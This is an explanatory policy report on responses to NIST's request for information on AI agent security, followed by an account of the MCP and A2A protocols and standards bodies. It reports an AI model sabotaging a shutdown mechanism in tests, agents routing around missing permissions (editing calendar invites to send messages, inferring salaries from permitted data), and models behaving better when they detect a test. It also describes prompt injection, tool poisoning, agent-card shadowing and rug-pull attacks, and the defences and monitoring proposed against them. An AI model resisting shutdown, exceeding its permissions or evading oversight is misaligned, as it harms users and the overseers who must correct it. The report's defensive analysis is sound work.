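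CAISI's shortlist of priority questions also omits most of those about relations between organisations, such as what model developers should tell the companies that build on their models, what those companies should tell users, and how agents should deal with outsiders and one another. Agent identity, which matters to all of these, was covered mainly in the NCCoE's separate paper. An organisation can restrict its own agent's permissions without consulting anyone, but a common format for disclosures is useful only if many companies adopt it. The shortlist was therefore better suited to collecting security advice than to finding out where agents need shared standards, which became the initiative's first aim in February.

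## What did companies, researchers and advocacy groups answer?

NIST published its own analysis of the answers, NIST AI 800-5 (Riggs et al.), in May 2026. Commenters widely agreed that agents bring new security threats and that security worries are a barrier to adoption. They also widely agreed that the basic principles of cybersecurity still apply to agents but need adapting. They saw several roles for the government, including advising companies on how to put security measures in place, helping them share information, and promoting standards.

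These findings support writing guidance for agents but are too general to settle its contents. The individual submissions are more useful for that. The Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, counted more than 80 substantive submissions. The documents it links to are numbered as high as 535, so CAISI probably received several hundred. More than half of the roughly 70 respondents on the institute's list are companies, including AI developers, security firms, a bank and defence contractors. About a dozen are trade associations, four are groups of university researchers, and the only regulator is the California Privacy Protection Agency.

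### Do agents need a new framework?

CAISI asked which threats agents face that ordinary software does not, and respondents disagreed. In *NIST RFI Response*, Mallah (2026) answered for the Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks from AI, that the threats differ in kind. In *Public Comment Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, Siskind, Shea and Chernin (2026) answered for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a national security think tank, that none of the threats they discuss is unique to agents. They see the scale of the problem as the main change for federal agencies.

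The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) offers a way to reconcile the two views. Securing inputs, monitoring actions and controlling access are old problems. But unlike an ordinary program, which follows predefined instructions, an agent interprets its input and chooses what to do, so an organisation also has to trust its judgement.

The disagreement had little effect on what people asked for. Mallah wants NIST to extend its existing security documents, and so do Siskind and colleagues, Amazon, Microsoft and most other respondents that the Technology Policy Institute reviewed. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, called agents an evolution of AI and asked NIST to concentrate on what is unique to them, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. The coalition also wanted NIST to publish early and revise often, because a rarely updated framework will fall behind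 the technology.

Siskind and colleagues made the most specific request, asking NIST to prioritize the versions of its security controls for AI agents and to publish interim advice for federal agencies that could not wait. NIST was already adapting its general catalogue of controls to particular uses of AI, but early in 2026 it had not finished the versions for agents, although federal agencies were already deploying agents.

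### Should developers secure the model or the system around it?

Respondents named indirect prompt injection more consistently than any other threat. The Frontier Model Forum, which large AI developers support, calls it one of the industry's biggest challenges. Respondents disagreed about where to put the defences.

Perplexity, which sells an AI search engine and agents, answered with *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which describes several layers of defence and a weakness in each. A filter can look for attacks before text reaches the model, but attacks are so rare that even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms. If one message in 10,000 contains an attack, a filter that catches every attack but also flags 1% of harmless messages would raise about 100 false alarms for each real attack. A model can also be trained to rank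 instructions by their source, known as instruction hierarchy, but this is only a learned behaviour, which an attacker may overcome.

The next layer limits what a successful attack can do. In a design called CaMeL, one model receives only the user's request and writes a plan for the task in code. A second model reads emails and web pages, and the software tracks everything that comes from them and keeps it from triggering sensitive operations. In the earlier example of the hidden contract deadline, the hostile email could not have added a step that marked another message as read, but it might still have distorted the summary. The drawback is that someone must specify in advance which sequences of actions are legitimate, which is hard when a user says "deal with the requests in my inbox".

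Li and colleagues therefore want at least one deterministic layer, in which ordinary code blocks certain actions whatever the model produces. A rule could limit how many files an agent can delete per hour, or restrict it to approved tools. They consider such rules the most mature defence available and asked NIST for a reference architecture that companies could use as a checklist.

Mallah makes a similar case against relying on one AI model to supervise another. An agent that can deceive a person may also be able to deceive the supervising model, whereas a fixed rule "cannot be deceived because it does not reason." That is true, but a rule can still be too loose. A rule that lets an agent pay any approved supplier will not stop it from paying the wrong one.

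Anthropic (2026) distinguishes four layers: the model, its tools, the scaffolding, and the environment in which the agent runs. Most security testing focuses on the model, but the scaffolding and environment determine how much damage a failure can do. A hijacked agent can do far more harm with access to stored passwords than in a sealed test environment. Anthropic therefore advises businesses to ask what would happen if an attack succeeded, as well as how likely it is to succeed.

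The Frontier Model Forum wants to combine fixed rules with defences that can reason, because conventional controls can restrict which tools an agent uses but were not made for the risks in the model itself. For example, if an assistant is allowed to send email, a fixed rule can check the recipient's address, but only a defence that can interpret the message can detect whether it gives away a trade secret.

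The Technology Policy Institute rightly lists the Forum among those who want a deterministic layer outside the model, but it omits the Forum's support for reasoning-based defences. Few respondents would rely on either kind of defence alone, and they differ mainly on which should take precedence. The case for a fixed rule is stronger for actions such as large payments, because a missed attack may lose the whole sum, while a false alarm causes a short delay.

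Outside the docket, researchers from Google, NVIDIA, Gray Swan AI and several universities reached a similar view in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026). They propose treating the model as an untrusted component and discuss how established system security principles could have prevented eleven real attacks. They also say the dominant approach in their field is to make the model more resistant to attack, so the respondents' emphasis on the surrounding system may not be typical of research on agents.

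Cognition AI, which makes coding agents, recommended running agents in virtual machines instead of containers. Each virtual machine has its own copy of the operating system's core, while containers on the same computer share one. An agent that breaks through the shared core may reach everything else on the machine.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, proposed that AI developers reserve agents' most powerful hacking capabilities for users with the expertise and internal controls to handle them. Developers already restrict access this way, but each sets its own opaque criteria, and approval from one company does not carry over to another. The foundation asked CAISI to develop a standard credential. CAISI had excluded the use of agents for cyberattacks from its request, so this proposal partly fills the gap.

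### Should NIST set minimum requirements or give flexible guidance?

Siskind and colleagues want minimum engineering requirements covering what an agent may do, how it calls tools, how its operator manages changes to it, and how to contain it. They propose that the federal government require its suppliers to comply, because NIST cannot impose the requirements on businesses. Agencies would test an agent before first use and again after significant changes.

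Siskind and colleagues' strongest argument is that most agent failures are "authority failures", in which someone let an agent do something it should never have been able to do. They recommend a method from Idaho National Laboratory that starts with the worst outcomes. For a payment agent, the worst outcome might be emptying the company's account. Engineers would trace the ways the agent could do this, then remove them, for instance by giving the agent its own account with a small balance. The method works only for disasters that someone has thought of, so they would add monitoring and human oversight for the rest.

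Mallah also favours using federal purchasing to set minimum standards, but expects clearer liability to have a greater effect. He argues that companies will adopt security practices once they know a failure exposes them to legal claims. He asked NIST to work with the relevant authorities to clarify how existing law on negligence, consumer protection and computer fraud applies to agents.

Trade associations asked for voluntary, risk-based guidance. Anthropic similarly argued that developers are still trying very different designs, and that a rule written for one may hold back a better one. It wants NIST to concentrate on definitions, tests and the exchange of evidence. It says companies in regulated industries cannot make an informed decision about an agent without a standard way to measure how vulnerable the agent is in their particular use.

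The banking groups' response partly tests this claim. The American Bankers Association filed with the Bank Policy Institute and its technology division, BITS. According to the Technology Policy Institute's index, they mainly addressed threats, security practices, deployment and wider policy, and paid less attention to CAISI's questions on assessment. Banks may still want better tests, and JPMorgan Chase answered on all five subjects.

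Anthropic's submission says market incentives broadly favour security, because large customers demand it before they use agents for sensitive work. But it also says that incentives among makers of agent tools reward "shipping fast and connecting broadly", and that nobody has agreed on what counts as secure enough. This is a good reason for a minimum standard, especially for tools used by individuals and small firms, who have less power to demand security.

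A requirement can also avoid much of the problem Anthropic describes if it specifies an outcome instead of a technique. "The agent must not be able to delete the backups" applies to any design, while "run the agent in a virtual machine" may become outdated. Outcomes are harder to check, though, so such requirements would increase the need for the tests Anthropic wants.

### How much should a person have to approve?

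Mallah wants a person to approve every action that is irreversible or has effects outside the organisation, since those effects may spread before anyone can respond. He also warns that employees who hand a job over to agents may lose the skill to notice mistakes or do the work themselves, so the company may not be able to use a shutdown button well even if it has one.

Li et al. and Anthropic both object that people who see too many approval requests stop reading them. Anthropic adds that an agent may take hundreds of actions in one session, and that people who must approve each one might as well do the task themselves. It suggests asking the user to review a plan at the start, and training the model to stop when it is unclear what the user wants. On the most complex tasks, Anthropic's Claude asked for clarification on 16.4% of turns, more than twice the rate on the simplest ones.

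Anthropic also found that experienced users of its coding agent approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but interrupted the agent more often while it worked. It concluded that oversight "has not decreased, it has moved." The figures support this for ordinary mistakes, which a user may notice and correct. They are weaker evidence about hijacking, because an attacker tries to keep the user from noticing anything unusual. Anthropic also acknowledges that its users do not represent everyone.

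Li and colleagues suggest that users set a level of risk above which the agent must ask. This would reduce interruptions, but it requires an estimate of each action's risk. If the model makes that estimate, a hijacked model may rate a harmful action as safe, so their own argument for deterministic rules applies here too.

Both sides would stop an agent before it deletes a production database. In practice, they disagree about routine actions that are irreversible. Under Mallah's rule, an agent that answers customers' emails would need approval for every reply, because each reply leaves the company and can't be unsent. The Technology Policy Institute cites Docusign's example of a $1 million contract renewal that no person checks. That example suggests a more workable rule, in which a company could require approval based on how much an action might cost as well as whether the company can undo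 it.

### Is misbehaviour by an untampered agent a security matter?

CAISI had already included this risk in its request. Anthropic replied that NIST's existing documents have no proper category for it, because they deal with outside attackers and with people who deliberately misuse a system. It gave an example in which a user tells an agent to delete "all emails from the last month and all emails from a specific person". The user means only that person's emails from the last month, but the agent deletes everything from the last month and everything that person ever sent. No attacker is involved, the agent has permission, and its reading of the instruction is reasonable.

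In another of Anthropic's examples, an agent without email access passes on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. In a third, an agent that cannot open the personnel system works out salaries from budgets, offer letters and public information, all of which it is allowed to read.

NIST's guidance on responding to cyber incidents, SP 800-61, does not fit these cases well. It defines an incident partly as something that happens "without lawful authority", and all seven of its illustrations begin with an attacker. According to the Technology Policy Institute, Microsoft also told NIST that the definition does not suit cases where an authorised agent causes harm. Anthropic asked NIST to develop shared terms for such failures, so that people could compare them across systems and begin to measure them.

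Researchers at Princeton University argued that unreliable behaviour is a security vulnerability even without an adversary. According to the Technology Policy Institute, the researchers want agents in critical infrastructure to be between 99.9% and 99.999% reliable, and say today's agents are not. An agent that performs 1,000 operations a day would fail about once a day at the lower figure and about once every 100 days at the higher one.

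Mallah is more concerned about an agent that pursues goals of its own. Like a dishonest employee, it could collect data and credentials through steps that are each permitted, without doing enough to trigger an alarm. As evidence that this deserves attention now, he cites tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Those tests used artificial scenarios and a model that has since been surpassed, and they do not show how often agents do this in real use. He wants evaluators to watch agents covertly for long periods under realistic conditions, because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it.

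The strongest argument against a separate category follows from Siskind and colleagues' point about authority. If an agent can empty a bank account, the company should remove that power whether the danger comes from a hacker, a misunderstanding or the agent's own goals. This reasoning works well for the payment agent but not for the salary example, where each permission was sensible and the harm came from combining them. Another practical worry is that security staff will have too many incidents to investigate if every error counts as one. Anthropic concedes that whether something counts as a failure often depends on the user's intentions and the consequences.

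The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST CAISI RFI 2025-0035* (2026) calls NIST's framing "dangerously incomplete" and asks for behavioural safety to be a separate domain. The organisation builds credentials for AI agents, so it would probably benefit from this change.

In October, NIST, NSA and CISA defined the "SI control incident", which covers only actions that nobody directed an agent to take. The definition might cover the agent that used the calendar to get around its lack of email access, but probably not the one that misread the request to delete emails, since that agent was trying to follow an instruction. In November, NIST listed an update to SP 800-61 as future work. Both steps address the gap that Anthropic and Microsoft described, although NIST had other reasons to act, including its May workshop on AI incidents.

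The same question arises when several agents work together. Mallah says that agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, produced new malware and hired people without any designer intending it. He therefore wants NIST to assess whole systems as well as single agents. Anthropic agrees that one compromised agent can mislead others, but thinks it is too early to prescribe how agents should interact. It adds that using several agents can improve security, for example by having one handle untrusted material in isolation.

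### What should developers disclose?

Mallah asked for an AI bill of materials, a list of the parts that make up an AI system, as did Siskind and colleagues. For an agent, Mallah would include the model, scaffolding, tools and any agents from other companies, along with their origins, versions and known weaknesses. Siskind and colleagues want federal agencies to demand such a list from every AI supplier, partly to reveal training data that the Chinese government may have shaped.

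Siskind and colleagues also warn in their comment that attackers can hide backdoors in agents. They give the example of ClawHub, a marketplace for "skills", add-ons that give an agent new abilities. The security firm Koi found 824 malicious skills among about 10,700, or roughly 8%. (The Koi article cited in the comment has 341 in its title, so the larger number presumably comes from a later count.) A bill of materials would help a company find out whether it had installed one of these skills, but only if someone had already identified that skill as malicious.

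A list of an agent's parts would be less useful for tools that run on another company's servers. Anthropic points out that the operator can change how such a tool behaves after a customer has approved it. The tool could start copying private conversations while its entry on the list stayed the same. Anthropic recommends that trusted organisations review tools, and that users first try any unreviewed tool in a sealed environment. It also wants developers to publish comparable test results, from which buyers would learn more about an agent's behaviour than from a list of its parts.

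Respondents disagreed more sharply about reporting incidents. Mallah wants the government to make brief reports mandatory above a certain scale or level of capability, because companies have good reasons to keep failures quiet. Anthropic asked NIST to encourage companies to share data. Mallah has the better argument about incentives, but a reporting duty needs a definition of what to report, and Anthropic is right that NIST had none for many failures specific to agents. The October practices include notifying the government and sharing information publicly, but both are voluntary.

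### Should the work start with identity?

The Better Identity Coalition told NIST that any discussion of agent security should begin with identity. The tools websites use to block automated visitors mainly detect automation and cannot establish that an agent has a customer's permission. The coalition asked for standard ways to tie an agent to the person it represents and limit it to particular tasks, without giving it that person's password. It also asked for records that can establish who was responsible when something goes wrong.

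The OpenID Foundation, which has maintained standards for logging in to websites for almost twenty years, submitted its *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* in 2026. According to the Technology Policy Institute, the foundation was among the respondents who want each agent to have its own verifiable identity, and it also proposed signed metadata. A digital signature lets a recipient check who issued the metadata and whether anyone has changed it since.

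Anthropic supports identifying agents to websites but wants each site's owner to decide how to treat them. It argues that if internet infrastructure companies block or charge identified agents by default, developers will have a reason to hide what their agents are. That incentive is real, but Anthropic also has a financial stake because it sells agents that browse the web and would have to pay such charges.

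The Computing Research Association and the Computing Community Consortium, which represent academic computer science, believe some of these problems first need research. They asked for work on how to tell people from agents and on guardrails that withstand attacks. They also urged NIST to create incentives for companies to build security in from the start. According to a summary on daily.dev, a site for software developers, they want researchers to reconsider two familiar techniques for use with agents: feeding a program random input to find faults, and cleaning input before the program uses it.

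### What did the answers leave out?

CAISI did not ask how security standards would affect competition, and the Technology Policy Institute found that few respondents brought it up. Small companies have fewer sales to spread compliance costs over. A standard can also favour firms whose products already meet it. If NIST adopted one company's design for agent identity, every rival would have to follow it.

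The institute names ACT, a trade association for app developers, as the only respondent to raise competition directly. ACT warned that guidance designed around the largest companies' resources could shut out small developers. But Anthropic also discussed competition, arguing that open protocols stop customers from becoming tied to one supplier and warning against letting a few gatekeepers control agents' tools.

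For now the institute sees little danger that one firm will shape the rules, since the submissions came from companies in many parts of the industry. This is weak evidence, because a few firms could still dominate each part, such as identity software or AI models. The institute is more persuasive when it asks NIST to examine the economic effects directly, because neither side has shown how large they would be.

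The list of respondents also lacks any consumer group, trade union, hospital or electricity company, as well as the AI developers Meta and xAI. Some of them may still have filed, because the list omits the Future of Life Institute, CNAS, the computing research groups and both coalitions, which all filed responses. But people affected by the mistakes of agents they didn't choose to use seem to have had few representatives.

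The submissions also contained little direct evidence about attacks. Anthropic says the threats it describes come from its own research and testing, not from observed incidents. The submissions are therefore a better guide to what specialists fear and recommend than to how often agents cause harm.

Respondents chose whether to take part, so counting the opinions in the docket gives little evidence of how common they are in the field. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) instead reports how leaders in industry, government and civil society rated the importance of different areas of AI security. Trusted systems for sharing information about threats and incidents ranked second, and a risk management framework for agents ranked tenth. CAISI asked only about agents, so its respondents gave them more attention.

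Many respondents also recommended things they sell. Okta, which sells identity software, asked for agents to have digital identities, and Splunk, which sells monitoring software, called for better monitoring standards. They may well be right, but their recommendations are weak evidence because they would profit from them. Anthropic and Perplexity are more convincing when they warn that defences inside the model can fail, since both sell agents and would gain from customers believing otherwise. This warning also benefits them somewhat, because it puts part of the responsibility on the businesses that deploy the agents.

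## How do open protocols connect agents to tools and to one another?

The second aim of NIST's initiative is to encourage open-source protocols for agents. Companies had released the two main ones before the initiative began. An agent uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to reach tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A) to hand work to another agent.

### What interoperability saves

Interoperability spares companies from writing separate code for every pair of systems. Suppose businesses want 10 agent products to work with 20 tools, such as calendars, databases and payment services. Without a shared protocol, programmers may have to write a connector for every combination, up to 10 × 20 = 200. With a shared protocol, each agent product and each tool needs a single implementation, or about 10 + 20 = 30. A 21st tool would need one more implementation instead of up to ten more connectors. The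 real saving is smaller, because nobody needs every combination and someone still has to set up accounts and permissions.

Agents that work with one another have the same problem, since ten agents form 45 pairs. Engineers in supply chains and financial services repeatedly had to write new code for each pairing, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). The foundation hosts both protocols, so it has an interest in this argument, and it gives no cost figures.

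Shared protocols suit agents particularly well because a language model can read a plain-English description of an unfamiliar tool and work out how to use it, whereas an ordinary program needs a programmer to do this. The drawback is that the model has to read whatever the tool's supplier wrote.

### How an agent uses a tool through MCP

Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, and the current version is dated 28 July 2026. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) defines three roles. The host is the application the person uses. It coordinates the model, enforces security policies and manages the connections, so it provides much of the scaffolding. A client is a component inside the host that communicates with exactly one server. A server is a program that offers tools or data, either on the person's computer or over the internet. An assistant with access to a calendar and a mailbox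 might therefore have one host, two clients and two servers.

In the dentist example, the assistant first has to find out when the patient is free. The exchange would go roughly like this under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers tools:

1. **Discovery.** The client asks the calendar server for a list of its tools. The server returns each tool's name, a description and the inputs it needs. One tool might be called "find_free_times" and need a start date and an end date.
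2. **Selection.** The host puts the descriptions into the model's input. The model picks "find_free_times" and fills in next week's dates.
3. **Call.** The client sends the server the tool's name and the two dates.
4. **Result.** The server looks in the calendar and replies that Tuesday and Thursday afternoons are free. The host adds the reply to the model's input, and the model decides what to do next.

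If the model writes a date in the wrong format, the server returns an error message that explains the mistake, so the model can correct it and try again. A server can also reply with a request for information from the user, such as which of two calendars to search. The client then repeats the call with the user's answer attached.

According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement, the main change in the July version was to make the protocol stateless. Earlier versions opened a session that the server had to track. Now every request contains everything needed to handle it, so a company that runs 50 copies of a server can send each request to whichever copy is free. If a tool needs continuity, the server issues an identifier, such as a shopping basket number, and the model includes it in later calls.

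The MCP specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call but doesn't require it, so an assistant that never asks for approval can still comply. The protocol also doesn't prescribe how a host should ask.

### How MCP attaches authorization

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional. A server that reports the weather, for example, may not need it. For servers on the web that need authorization, the specification relies on OAuth, a standard that lets a program get limited access to a service without holding the user's password.

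*The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) describes a desktop assistant that has to fetch a board presentation from a company's file store. The assistant has never used the file store, so its first request contains no credential. The file store rejects the request and directs the assistant to the authorization server, which issues credentials for the file store. The assistant opens the authorization server's page in the user's browser, where the user logs in and approves the access. The authorization server then issues an access token, which the assistant must include in every later request to the file store.

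Two rules limit the damage if a dishonest party obtains a token. First, the assistant must name the server it wants the token for, and that server must reject tokens meant for any other. Second, a server may not pass the assistant's token to another service. If the file store keeps its documents with a separate storage company, it needs its own credential there. Without these rules, a dishonest server could use a token it received elsewhere in the user's name.

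The assistant can also gain permissions during a job. If it holds a read-only token and tries to delete a file, the file store should reject the request and identify the missing permission. The assistant can then ask the user for it. This is better than requesting every permission at the start, although it adds more approval requests, which people may stop reading.

### How one agent hands work to another

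Google published A2A in April 2025, and the first stable version, 1.0, followed on 12 March 2026. A tool usually does one defined thing and returns a result. Another company's agent may take hours, ask questions or decline the task, and the agent that delegated the task can't see its model, memory, tools or plans. Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0* that the protocol therefore standardizes only what the agents exchange.

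An agent publishes an "agent card", a file that describes its skills, its address and how to log in. A client, usually another agent, reads the card and sends a message. The remote agent can answer at once or open a task with its own ID. The task then moves through a fixed set of states: it can be submitted, in progress, or paused for more information or authorization, and it ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. Anything the remote agent produces, such as a report or a booking confirmation, is called an "artifact". The client can check on the task periodically, keep a connection open for updates, or leave an address where the remote agent can notify it.

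For authorization, the card lists the login methods the agent accepts. The remote agent must also check the caller's rights on every operation, as AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) points out, and must do so before revealing whether a task exists. Otherwise a stranger could find out which tasks exist by trying thousands of task numbers.

The pause for authorization is useful in long jobs. If a travel agent's software finds a flight but needs approval to pay, it can pause the task and explain why, and the calling agent can pass the request to its own user. Pausing doesn't itself grant permission. Ghumare adds that the credential should go directly to the agent that asked for it, because if it were passed through a chain of agents, each of them could read it.

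### Both protocols in one errand

The A2A project recommends "MCP for tools and A2A for agents". The dentist appointment could use both, if the practice had an agent of its own:

1. The patient's assistant uses MCP to read the patient's calendar and finds that Tuesday and Thursday afternoons are free.
2. It reads the practice's agent card and uses A2A to ask for an appointment at one of those times.
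3. The practice's agent opens a task and uses MCP to search the practice's booking system. The only opening is on Thursday with a different dentist, so it pauses the task and asks whether that is acceptable.
4. The assistant asks the patient, who agrees, and sends the answer over A2A.
5. The practice's agent changes the booking through MCP and completes the task with a confirmation.
6. The assistant uses MCP to update the patient's calendar.

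The assistant and the practice's agent share only what they put in their messages, so the assistant never gets access to the booking system and the practice's agent never sees the patient's calendar.

The practice could also have offered rescheduling as a single MCP tool, which would be simpler and probably good enough for a small task. A2A is more useful when the other agent has to negotiate or work for a long time. The boundary is not strict, and the A2A project accepts that an agent might offer some well-defined skills through MCP.

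### What the protocols leave open

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets a server label a tool as read-only or destructive, which could help a host decide when to ask the user for approval. But its maintainers stress that every such label is a hint, and clients must treat it as untrusted unless it comes from a trusted server. The specification leaves it to others to decide which servers to trust. A server's operator could falsely label a calendar tool as read-only when it can delete every entry, so a host that skips approval for read-only tools depends on the operator's honesty.

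Attackers can also hide instructions for the model in a tool's description, which is a form of prompt injection called "tool poisoning". This can work even if the model never calls the tool, because the host has already put the description into the model's input.

A client may know a server's web address without knowing whether that address belongs to the company the user has in mind. The name an MCP server gives itself doesn't identify its owner, since two servers can use the same name. A2A has a similar weakness. In what Ghumare calls shadowing, an attacker copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address, so that work goes to the attacker.

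Version 1.0 of A2A specifies how to sign a card digitally. The client still has to decide whether to trust the signer, because a fraudulent dental practice can put a valid signature on its own card. A2A also has no standard registry where a client could look up the right agent.

MCP keeps servers apart, so a server can't read the whole conversation or inspect other servers, but the model may receive results from all of them. An agent that can read medical records through one server and send email through another could copy a diagnosis into an email with two valid calls, and neither server would detect a problem. The specification recommends showing users the contents of a tool call before the client sends it, but this would help only if users read them.

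An OAuth token doesn't solve this problem either. Dissanayaka notes that OAuth records the user's consent once, but the agent may act on it hundreds of calls later in ways the user never imagined. The token shows that the user granted access, not that they would want the agent to send a particular email.

Protocols can't prevent all of these problems, because no message format can prove that a supplier is honest, just as a web browser's encrypted connection doesn't prove that an online shop is. Somebody has to judge suppliers, whether it is the host's maker, the business that uses the host or a registry operator. But protocols and registries can make that judgement easier, for example by recording when a tool changes, and the measurements so far suggest that they could do much more to help.

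### What researchers found on MCP servers

*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) summarizes an early study of 1,899 open-source MCP servers, which found that 7.2% had general security vulnerabilities and 5.5% showed tool poisoning. Common faults included missing authentication and careless input handling, both familiar from ordinary software.

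*A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) covered 8,401 projects from six online marketplaces and classified more than half as low-value or abandoned. The number of available servers is therefore a poor measure of how many are useful. Abandoned servers that people still use are also a security concern, because nobody is likely to fix their flaws.

*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, July 2026) examined servers that anyone on the internet could reach. Padilla confirmed 640 working servers, tested 414 of them and found 68 vulnerabilities worth reporting. These included SQL injection, which programmers have long been able to prevent reliably. More alarming, the confirmed servers had 687 tools that could run system commands without access controls. A stranger who can run commands on a computer may be able to take it over.

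Padilla also found that 91.8% of the tested servers, or about 380, did not use OAuth. Some of these servers may not need it because they offer only public information or check callers in a different way. Servers open to the whole internet are likely to be less protected than those inside company networks, so the percentage probably doesn't hold for MCP servers in general.

Of the confirmed servers, 41.6% disappeared within three days. Padilla takes this, less convincingly, as a sign that people deploy servers quickly and without a security review. The servers may equally have been short experiments, and a server's disappearance doesn't show whether anybody reviewed it.

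*Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census from September, examined how servers change after they enter an MCP registry. Half of the servers with more than one version had changed their description, software packages or address between versions. Two in five had done so without changing their identifiers, and 370 had moved to a different host under the same name.

Many of these moves may be innocent, since companies often change hosting providers. But to an outsider, an innocent move can look the same as a "rug pull", in which an operator wins users' trust with a harmless tool and then replaces it with a harmful one. The registry keeps no versions of tool definitions, so a business that approved a tool in June can't use the registry to check whether the definition had changed by September.

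A host could save each tool description the user approves and ask for approval again if the description changes. This would catch a server that rewrites its description, but not one that changes what the tool does and leaves the description the same. Anthropic raised this second problem in its answer to CAISI.

The rates in these studies aren't comparable because the researchers examined different groups of servers and looked for different faults. The researchers also counted weaknesses and suspicious changes, so their results don't establish how often attackers have exploited the weaknesses.

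### Who governs the protocols, and who uses them

MCP and A2A now both belong to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF). The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, launched the AAIF in December 2025. A2A joined on 17 August 2026, but it had been with the Linux Foundation since Google donated it in June 2025. IBM's competing protocol for communication between agents merged into A2A in August 2025.

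The AAIF argues that direct competitors will rely on a shared protocol only if none of them controls it. That is plausible. Neutral governance gives companies some protection against a rival changing the rules to suit its own products, but it doesn't guarantee them equal influence. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) lists Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI among the foundation's key backers, and the chair of the foundation's governing board, David Nalley, works for Amazon Web Services.

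Stability is a more immediate concern for developers. A2A 1.0 broke software written for the previous version, and MCP's July release also required developers to rewrite code. The same release introduced a policy requiring the MCP project to announce a feature's retirement at least twelve months before removing it.

The foundation's membership has grown quickly. Axios, citing the AAIF, reports that it had fewer than 40 members at its launch in December 2025, and the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026) gives a total of 247 as of 13 August 2026. Joining shows interest in the protocols, but members don't have to use them.

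In July 2026, the MCP project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software development kits. This is far more than the number of developers, because automated systems often download the same kit again each time they build or test a program. In the July announcement, the director of AI strategy at Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring other software, said that agents now make nearly 20% of the interactive queries on its service each month, and credited MCP adoption for this. That figure is closer to actual use, but it comes from only one company, whose customers are mostly technical.

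More than 150 organisations supported A2A in April 2026, and the AAIF gave the same figure in August. The protocol's use in large companies' products is more informative. Huawei has made A2A the standard link between its phone assistant, Celia, and agents inside apps, and Tencent's WeChat is adopting it so that people can send messages and start calls through an assistant. Google, Microsoft and Amazon support A2A on their cloud platforms. The AAIF doesn't report how many tasks agents exchange through it.

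## Who writes standards for agents, and what can the US government add?

Anthropic and Google each published a protocol for agents without needing anyone's permission, and other developers are doing the same. Personal Agent Protocol's *An open protocol for every company and every personal agent* describes one such protocol, nicknamed "Poppy". A hotel could use it to let any agent search for rooms, show reservations only after the guest signs in, and require the guest's approval for a booking. A formal standards body adds a process in which competitors and critics can change the text before it becomes a standard. In the United States, most of these bodies are private.

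### How the US makes standards, and how the EU and China differ

A committee of engineers from companies, universities and government agencies typically writes a US standard. The members draft it, answer objections and revise it until they reach consensus, which requires broad agreement and a fair hearing for objectors, but not unanimity. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits the organisations that run such committees. It also represents the US in the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), where each member country has one vote.

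The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires federal agencies to use voluntary consensus standards instead of writing their own, unless that would be unlawful or impractical. NIST helps committees produce these standards. For example, if developers disagreed about the credential an agent shows to a website, NIST could invite them to a meeting and test which of two formats is harder to forge. It could also draft text for the weak parts and send a scientist to argue for it, though the committee could still reject the draft.

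The European Commission has more influence over EU standards. It can formally request a standard from the European standards organisations, whose expert committees then write it. If the Commission accepts the result and lists it in the EU's official journal, products that follow the standard are legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. China's government has even more influence, because a state agency plans and issues national standards, some of them compulsory, although companies and industry associations do much of the drafting.

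A government can set priorities and deadlines, but it can't make engineers agree on time. In 2023 the European Commission requested standards to support the AI Act by April 2025, and the committees writing them missed the deadline.

### What the international committees have produced

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint AI committee, SC 42. ANSI provides its secretariat, so the US already has an administrative role there. The committee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation should manage AI systems of any kind.

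Two of its other projects could be useful for agents. In October 2024, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) clarified the scope of ISO/IEC 24970, a planned standard for logging events in AI systems. It also supported a nine-month delay to ISO/IEC 42102, a taxonomy of AI methods and capabilities, over the United Kingdom's objection. The new publication date is April 2027, almost two and a half years after Anthropic released MCP.

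Work aimed specifically at agents is at an earlier stage. In December 2025 the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, told SC 42 about a new project to survey trust frameworks for agents (ITU, *LS/o on new work item of TR.ltf-AAI*, 2025). Such notices, and the lists of proposed standards that ISO (2026) circulates for all three organisations, help them avoid duplicating work. In May, SC 42's parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026), was still asking its members what it should standardise next.

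### What the internet's engineers are working on

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) maintains many of the internet's basic protocols. Its participants speak as individuals rather than as national delegates, and countries don't vote. Several of its groups work on agents, and their names can make them sound more alike than they are.

*W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) gives an example of two groups working on separate problems. The AI Preferences group is developing a way for publishers to state whether AI developers may train models on their pages, but it doesn't try to identify visiting programs or enforce publishers' wishes. The Web Bot Auth group is working on a way for programs to prove their identity cryptographically when they visit a website. The IETF formed Web Bot Auth in October 2025 and planned to have its main specifications ready for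 approval in April 2026, according to *WG Action* (IETF, 2025). Flanagan described the work as still under way in October 2026.

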